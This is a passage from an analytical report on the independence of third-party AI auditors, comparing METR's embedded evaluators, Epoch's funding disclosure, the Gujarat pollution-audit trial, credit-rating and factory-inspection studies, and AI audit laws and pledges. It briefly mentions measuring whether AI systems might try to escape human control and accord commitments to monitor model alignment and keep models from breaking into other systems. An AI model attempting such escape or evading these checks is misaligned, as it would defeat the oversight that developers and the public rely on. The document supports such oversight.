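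The objection about friendship is strong, and evidence from banking supports it. A review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned after the 2008 crisis found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they worked in. Those supervisors were public employees with legal authority, whereas Anthropic can send its evaluators home. Yet Chiodo also says that a million documents are useless to auditors without access to people. Auditors who have long, frank conversations with engineers will lose some distance from them. The sensible response is to limit that loss, for example by moving evaluators to another company every year or two and having colleagues who never visit the office review their conclusions.

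METR's team at Anthropic has six people with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November reports but left in the unwelcome finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. The redactions don't appear to have changed the verdict, but they left readers with little evidence for it besides METR's word.

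Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why evaluators should share their evidence even if they are beyond suspicion. Nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Evaluators of catastrophic AI risk still rely largely on personal judgement, whereas accountants apply rules that other accountants can check. The field can't develop standards from those judgements if the reasons for them stay secret. Independence makes a verdict more believable, but other experts still need the evidence to find out whether it is right.

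The simplest improvement would be to stop companies from dismissing their evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal requirement could help a great deal if it also protected the evaluators' access after a bad report. It would help much less if each company could still pick a replacement.

### Who funds the rule-makers

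AVERI, Brundage's institute, has a milder version of the problem. Kahn reports that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include foundations, individuals, an AI insurance company, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models.

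Brundage says the AI company employees who donate to AVERI would love to see more accountability, and they may well be giving against their employers' wishes. But such employees often own shares in their companies, so they could also lose money if audits became strict. Brundage adds that no donor provides a majority of the funds. This is only mildly reassuring, since losing a donor who gave 30% would also hurt. The strongest point in AVERI's favor is that it doesn't intend to sell audits. But it plans pilot audits with companies and helps write standards, and a standard that is too soft could do more damage than one lenient audit. For each pilot, AVERI should publish how much of its money came from people at the company involved.

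ForHumanity doesn't audit anyone either, but it earns money from audit firms and also inspects their work. The firms owe it licence fees when they receive revenue from audits, and auditors pay to qualify. If it found that its busiest licensee was issuing certificates carelessly, withdrawing the licence would reduce its income. The charity calls itself independent of auditors and advisers, and it has some safeguards. Its licence terms are non-negotiable and identical for similar uses, and a national accreditation service is supposed to check the audit firms separately. Still, the PCAOB has a better arrangement, because most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and investment dealers, so it doesn't lose a customer when it punishes an audit firm.

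Hidden funding can cast doubt on an evaluator's independence. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Epoch apologised for not being more open and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI sooner.

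There is no good evidence that the money influenced Epoch's work. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure that OpenAI, its funder, had announced. Differences in the model and in the computing power it used may explain the gap. Epoch was probably independent in fact, but by hiding its funder it had given outsiders good reason to doubt its independence. Its promise to keep some solutions from OpenAI was a better safeguard than the verbal agreement, because it let Epoch check the scores without having to trust OpenAI.

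## Evidence on whether independence changes audit results

Epoch accepted money from OpenAI and still published a score that OpenAI probably did not welcome. One case can't establish whether payment usually sways auditors. To find out, researchers would have to change who chooses and pays the auditor, keep everything else the same, and compare the audit reports with the truth. A trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat came fairly close to this design.

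### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while taking all the readings at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not measuring anything.

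The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The researchers made four changes:

- Assignment: they picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Pooled fees: a central fund paid auditors a flat $900 or so per audit, whatever they reported.
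- Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To score an auditor, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

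error = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of re-check readings

Dividing by the standard deviation put pollutants with different units on one scale. The researchers then averaged the errors for water and air separately, and took the mean of the two averages.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found only 41% within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

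Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks found it. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 points less often at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the trial.

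About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

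The regulator's habits explain why only the worst polluters responded. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Accuracy pay started a year after the others, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. However, the researchers had also just reassigned auditors and shown them how their first-year readings scored, so accuracy pay may not explain the whole increase.

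Weaker evidence suggests that re-checks alone helped. Audit firms whose clients had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised those plants could be re-checked too.

The higher fee probably did little on its own, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. The changes also depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the re-checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason not to measure. The trial is therefore strong evidence for independence combined with proper funding and checking, but it doesn't show that independence alone would have worked.

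Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant. They warn that the estimate of the damage avoided is uncertain.

### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Most studies without random assignment find effects in the same direction, but smaller ones. The credit-rating agency S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before S&P's switch, but afterwards the difference disappeared.

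S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. This lowered the bonds' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in a high fee or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain unless the fees played some part.

The main difficulty is that companies may share more information with an agency they pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a study of the same change, found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have been better informed. AI auditors face the same trade-off, because a developer may share more evidence with an evaluator it trusts.

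Changing who pays for ratings can replace one conflict of interest with another, because investors do not always want strict ratings either. Fazeli (2020) reports in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tends to upgrade bonds that offer a higher yield. Its customers may want to hold such bonds without setting aside extra capital. Qin and Zhou found in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict.

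*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers a much larger sample of 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company. The inspectors looked for violations of the buyers' labour codes, such as child labour or blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per visit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They also recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before.

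Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. But the payer wasn't assigned at random. Buyers usually decided who paid, and although interviews suggested that they ignored a factory's record when deciding, they might have been more likely to charge factories that were already improving. The study also had no re-checks like those in Gujarat, so we can't tell whether inspectors missed violations or there were none to find.

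Training mattered too. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two, while the difference associated with who paid was only 0.6 violations. An AI audit scheme that guaranteed independence but neglected auditors' skill could easily find fewer problems overall.

### Why honest auditors are affected too

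Gujarat's auditors must often have known that they were inventing numbers. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that such deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most biased auditors believe they are being fair.

Suppose the medicines chatbot's auditor finds that three months of pharmacist reviews are missing. The company says the pharmacist was ill and a colleague did the work. If the auditor hopes to keep the client, she may accept this as reasonable, though she would have asked a less valued client for proof. People tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and to examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without noticing, so she can be too lenient without deciding to lie. The next year, a tougher verdict would mean admitting that she had been too lenient, so she may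 let something slightly worse pass.

An honest auditor can still give a biased report, because she reports what she believes and the bias has already changed what she believes. The threat of punishment doesn't help much, because she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. A lawsuit is also remote and uncertain, while a client's displeasure is immediate. Investigators who look for an email that proves corrupt intent will usually find nothing, because there was no such intent.

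*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this theory on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told to imagine that an outside investor had. No real client or fee was involved. The auditors had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, and their consent form mentioned bias, so they were probably on their guard. When the researchers asked what the correct figures should be, the two groups' answers differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

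In a second experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. The researchers then asked each adviser for a private, impartial valuation, and offered a bonus for coming close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Even advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, were biased. On average they thought their role had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million.

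These volunteers had argued for one side before they tried to be impartial, which auditors are not supposed to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a pre-audit adviser who later audits the same client than about an auditor who has only audited. It supports ForHumanity's separation of the two jobs, and it suggests that a bonus for accuracy can't undo the effect of having been on the client's side. In a third experiment, a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client didn't clearly increase the bias, which is only mildly reassuring about evaluators who spend months inside an AI company.

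### From smokestacks to AI

Paying for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but not in the valuation experiment. A likely reason is that Gujarat's auditors could get the right answer by taking the measurement, while the advisers in the experiment had to rely on judgement. AI audits involve both measurement and judgement.

The Gujarat results carry over best to facts that a second auditor can check, such as whether a filter was running or how many monthly reviews a pharmacist signed. They carry over less well to test scores, because honest auditors can get different ones. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers to 4% of questions, and two auditors each put their own random sample of 1,000 questions to it. The typical difference between their error rates is:

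√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9 percentage points

A gap of up to about 1.7 points between an audit and a re-check would be unremarkable. Differences in phrasing, software settings or model version could widen it further. A re-check could expose an auditor who reported 1% instead of 4%, but cutting an auditor's fee over a one-point gap would be unfair.

For a risk rating such as "very low but not negligible", there may be nothing to re-check. Bond ratings are a closer comparison because they are also forecasts about rare events, but enough bonds default for researchers to eventually find out which agencies were too generous. Testing AI risk ratings the same way would require enough AI catastrophes to compare them with. Judgements of this kind also leave the most room for unconscious bias, so independence probably matters most for these ratings, even though its effect on them is the hardest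 to measure.

None of these studies examined AI auditors. The Epoch and METR cases don't isolate the effect of independence, because the outsiders also differed from the developers in other ways, such as the model version they tested or the evidence they had. A better test would be to give two equally skilled teams the same access to the same model, with the developer choosing and paying one team and a third party choosing and paying the other. If researchers repeated this across enough models, they could measure how much the findings depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

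The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI auditing. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their power. If nobody acts on an AI audit, a more accurate report won't necessarily make the system safer.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor; dismissal after a bad report | A body to make assignments, and enough qualified firms to choose from | The company's control over access and publication |
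| Pooled fees | Fees that depend on pleasing the client; fees too low for proper work | A levy or fund, and someone to set the price | Auditors who take the money and do little |
| Re-audits | Invented or careless findings | Paying twice for part of the work; a second team with access to secrets | Judgements that have no agreed right answer |
| Rotation | Familiarity; the urge to defend last year's verdict | Each new team has to learn the system | Leniency meant to attract the next client |
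| Liability | Fraud and gross carelessness that come to light | Insurance and legal fees | Bias the auditor doesn't notice; harm nobody traces |

Gujarat already had rotation and the threat of striking auditors off before the trial, but its audits were still unreliable, so neither remedy seems strong enough alone. Rotation may still be a useful addition, because a long relationship can make the assessor generous. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Moore and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that studies of compulsory rotation among audit firms had mixed results. They proposed that clients hire each audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and then be required to change firms.

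A fixed term would suit frontier AI better than a new auditor every year, since a team might need months to understand a developer's systems. Five years seems too long in a fast-moving field, but two or three would give auditors time to learn and some protection from being dismissed after an unfavorable report.

Random assignment and pooled fees work best together. A company that can choose its auditor still rewards leniency, even if someone else pays the fee. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of audit firms. The Gujarat trial had 42 in its first year, many more than could audit a frontier developer in depth today. A regulator could introduce assignment much sooner for ordinary products such as hiring software or the hospital's chatbot.

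When there is no measurement to repeat, a second team could judge the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. Moore and colleagues also want auditors to write their own assessments rather than approve the client's, because people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves. By this reasoning, METR should be less prone to bias when it writes a risk assessment than when it reviews Anthropic's. But the evidence is mixed. In the 2010 experiment, auditors who calculated their own figures before seeing the company's were no less biased than the others.

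Moore and colleagues describe another proposal, in which insurers would hire the auditors. A company would buy insurance against claims over false accounts, and investors could judge from the premium how far the insurer trusted those accounts. An insurer of AI systems would also have a good reason to find faults that could lead to claims, but this incentive has the same gaps as an auditor's liability.

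These remedies all concern the auditor, but a company can also use its contracts to distort what the public learns. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information, and the public rarely sees the terms. Suppose a developer commissions assessments from three unbiased evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a serious problem. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so if the developer can publish only the report it likes best, the public will see a clean report almost half the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Those terms should require the developer to register each assessment before it begins and to publish at least its conclusion.

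## What laws and pledges require of AI auditors

Only someone with legal power over developers can assign their auditors or make them register every assessment. Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI audits, but under all the rules compared here, a company or its supplier still picks its own routine auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did before the trial.

As of December 2026, only two of these rules require companies to undergo outside audits: New York City's law on hiring software and Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the largest online platforms. Illinois has passed an audit requirement for frontier developers that starts in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. An EU code of practice and an accord between the White House and six AI companies are voluntary.

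| Rule | Who needs an audit | Who may audit | Test of independence | What others get to see | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers whose software largely decides hiring or promotion | Any independent auditor | No part in making, selling or using the tool; no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit | Selection rates and impact ratios | No action required under this law |
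| EU, DSA Article 37 (in force) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Organisations with proven expertise | No related services for 12 months before or after; ten years at most; no fee tied to the result | The audit report, with redactions | The platform adopts the recommendations or explains why not; the Commission can fine it for breaches |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, since 2025) | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Qualified outside evaluators | No dependence on the developer and no control by it over the conclusions | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | The developer takes the result into account; the Commission can enforce the AI Act |
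| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A qualified third party | No financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029) | Nobody | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | No interest likely to impair judgement; for state-designated auditors, no fee tied to the result | Details of auditors and their methods | No set consequence for the company |
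| White House Accord (voluntary, September 2026) | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | None stated | Auditors report to a board committee | The company fixes the problem and the committee oversees it |

None of the rules in the table would cover the maker of the medicines chatbot, because it sells no hiring software and is neither a giant platform nor a frontier developer. Medical-device law might still apply to it. If not, a hospital that wanted an audit would have to ask for one in its contract.

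### What New York City's law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest AI audit law. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. HackerRank's plagiarism detector had this kind of audit.

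The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. Because these last restrictions cover only the period of the audit, someone could leave the vendor's accounts department and start auditing its software a few days later, unless the city decided that she couldn't be impartial.

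For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the audits that employers were supposed to post. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit had broken the law.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% therefore needs an audit. If it moves ten points from the score to the interview, it no longer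 needs one, although the tool still helps to decide who gets the job. The employer does not have to publish the weights or file its reasoning with anyone.

A website with no audit on it is therefore weak evidence. The employer may have no such tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have a covered tool and be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". It makes the compliance rate impossible to calculate:

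compliance rate = employers that posted an audit ÷ employers that needed one

The 18 posted audits don't establish a compliance rate, because it is not known how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The rate would be 46% if 10% of the employers used one and 8% if 60% did.

Employers also have good reason to read the law narrowly. A rejected applicant could cite a poor impact ratio in a discrimination suit, while an employer that publishes nothing faces a fine only if the city investigates. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year of it could in theory lead to about $546,500 in fines.

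*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reviewed how New York City's consumer protection department enforced the city's law on automated hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

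These are only possible cases, since the Comptroller's staff could not see the employers' weights from outside either. Still, such a large difference suggests that the department had not looked very hard. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because people seldom know when software has rejected them.

Vague wording has caused trouble for auditors too. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide for themselves what counts as a covered tool and who counts as an independent auditor.

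A better law would make every large employer declare whether it uses screening software and how much weight it gives the output. The city could then check the declaration against the employer's records, and a false statement would be much easier to prove than a missing audit. Better reporting would not fix another weakness of Local Law 144, which is that it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a very low impact ratio can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

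### Europe's platform audits and model evaluations

Article 37 of the DSA avoids New York's main problem because platforms do not decide whether they are covered. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an outside audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the DSA, which include assessing the risks from recommender systems, the often AI-based software that chooses what each user sees.

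Article 37 has the most precise test of independence among the rules compared here. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The ban on later work is especially useful because an auditor who hopes for a consulting contract has a reason to be lenient. Ten years is generous compared with the five-year limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although that limit applies only to the lead partner, not the firm.

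Platforms have to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditor reaches one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has a month to adopt them or to justify doing something else. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

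The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model alongside their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is understandable when good evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so the Commission should ask to see who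 applied and why the developer turned them down.

The code also calls for an evaluation, which need not produce a pass or fail result. The developer decides how the results affect the model's release and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

Article 92 of the AI Act provides a stronger check by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is close to how auditors were assigned in the Gujarat trial. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. But it can use this power only to investigate particular doubts about compliance or risk, so developers won't necessarily face such an evaluation every year.

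### Illinois: auditing a company against its own promises

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers, and Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification.

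The Illinois act's audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires the framework to address subjects including catastrophic risk, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The auditor then checks whether the developer complies with its framework.

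Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models". The phrase could mislead, because the developer writes the framework and therefore many of the audit criteria. Suppose one company promises to spend two months testing each new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises two days. If both keep their promises, the auditor should find both compliant on this point. If the more careful company stops after six weeks, it fails, although it has tested far more thoroughly than its competitor. A developer that worries about its audit therefore has a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, because outsiders can read them and complain about weak ones.

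Illinois bars anyone with a financial interest in the developer from auditing it, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Owning shares would surely count as a financial interest, but an ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. Accenture would be a harder case because it is both an evaluator and a customer of Anthropic.

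Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must separately report critical safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety authority. An auditor can compare these reports with the developer's internal logs to look for unreported incidents.

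Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderate audit of a frontier developer would cost at least $1 million, so a company that cared only about money might risk skipping its first audit. Later fines and bad publicity make this a poor long-term plan, but a penalty tied to revenue, as in the EU, would deter the largest developers much more effectively.

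### California and Virginia: rules for auditors first

California's existing frontier law, SB 53, lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices, and it gives the state ways to verify the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Two acts of September 2026 address part of that need.

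California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors whom the state recognises as expert. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the act, which lists several things the agency must consider. The auditor needs enough technical staff and a way to manage conflicts of interest. It may charge the company it audits reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control and not depend on the company for its operations or management.

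These are sensible conditions, though a company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's status, and must consider grounds that include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what auditors can realistically test, but the resulting standards will affect their employers, so the state should publish who argued for what.

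SB 813 will help companies find a competent evaluator if they want one, but it expressly does not require any company to undergo an audit. In a press release, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, credits it with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", which overstates what it does. A recognised auditor has to report each year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at the companies it examined. It can redact these reports if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the originals for five years.

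Companies have a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Courts will need to apply this rule carefully, because a company can undergo an audit and ignore the findings.

An earlier draft of the act, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a special commission with two sets of standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and another for substantially exceeding it. The final act includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. Two grades would have given buyers more information than a statement that an auditor is qualified.

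The companion act, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines that term as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon may not need to register.

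A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not look for a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have banned taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final version mentions only a restriction during the audit. An auditor who plans to apply soon after signing the report has much the same motive to be lenient as one who applies during the audit.

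Anyone can report misconduct to the registry. The agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Audit firms may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of these rules, including those on independence, because their profession already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the act, the state's accountancy board must investigate.

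Registration is weaker than licensing. A licensing body checks that applicants are competent before they may work, while a registry mainly records who they are and gives the state a way to remove them. Buyers may miss the difference because registered auditors must display their state number in advertisements, which looks like an endorsement.

Virginia may go further by licensing independent AI auditors. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could do this and to recommend a law, but the act imposes nothing on auditors or developers yet. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California bills and commented on the one in Illinois.

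Licensing auditors would be worthwhile if the exam tested the skills an audit needs. Checking documents and testing models take different skills, so one general licence would be a mistake. Strict entry rules could leave so few auditors that a regulator would have nobody to assign. A state could begin with separate licences for different kinds of work and tighten the requirements as more people qualify.

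### The White House Accord and its deadlines

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of protection for frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
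- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is sound in principle and resembles financial auditing, where the auditor also answers to independent directors. But the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

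The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised that by 31 December 2026 they will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

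Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its own deadline, and receive the report in 2028. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because an audit needs criteria and the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. Starting early could be useful if the auditors get to criticise draft standards, but an auditor who helped write them would later be judging its own work.

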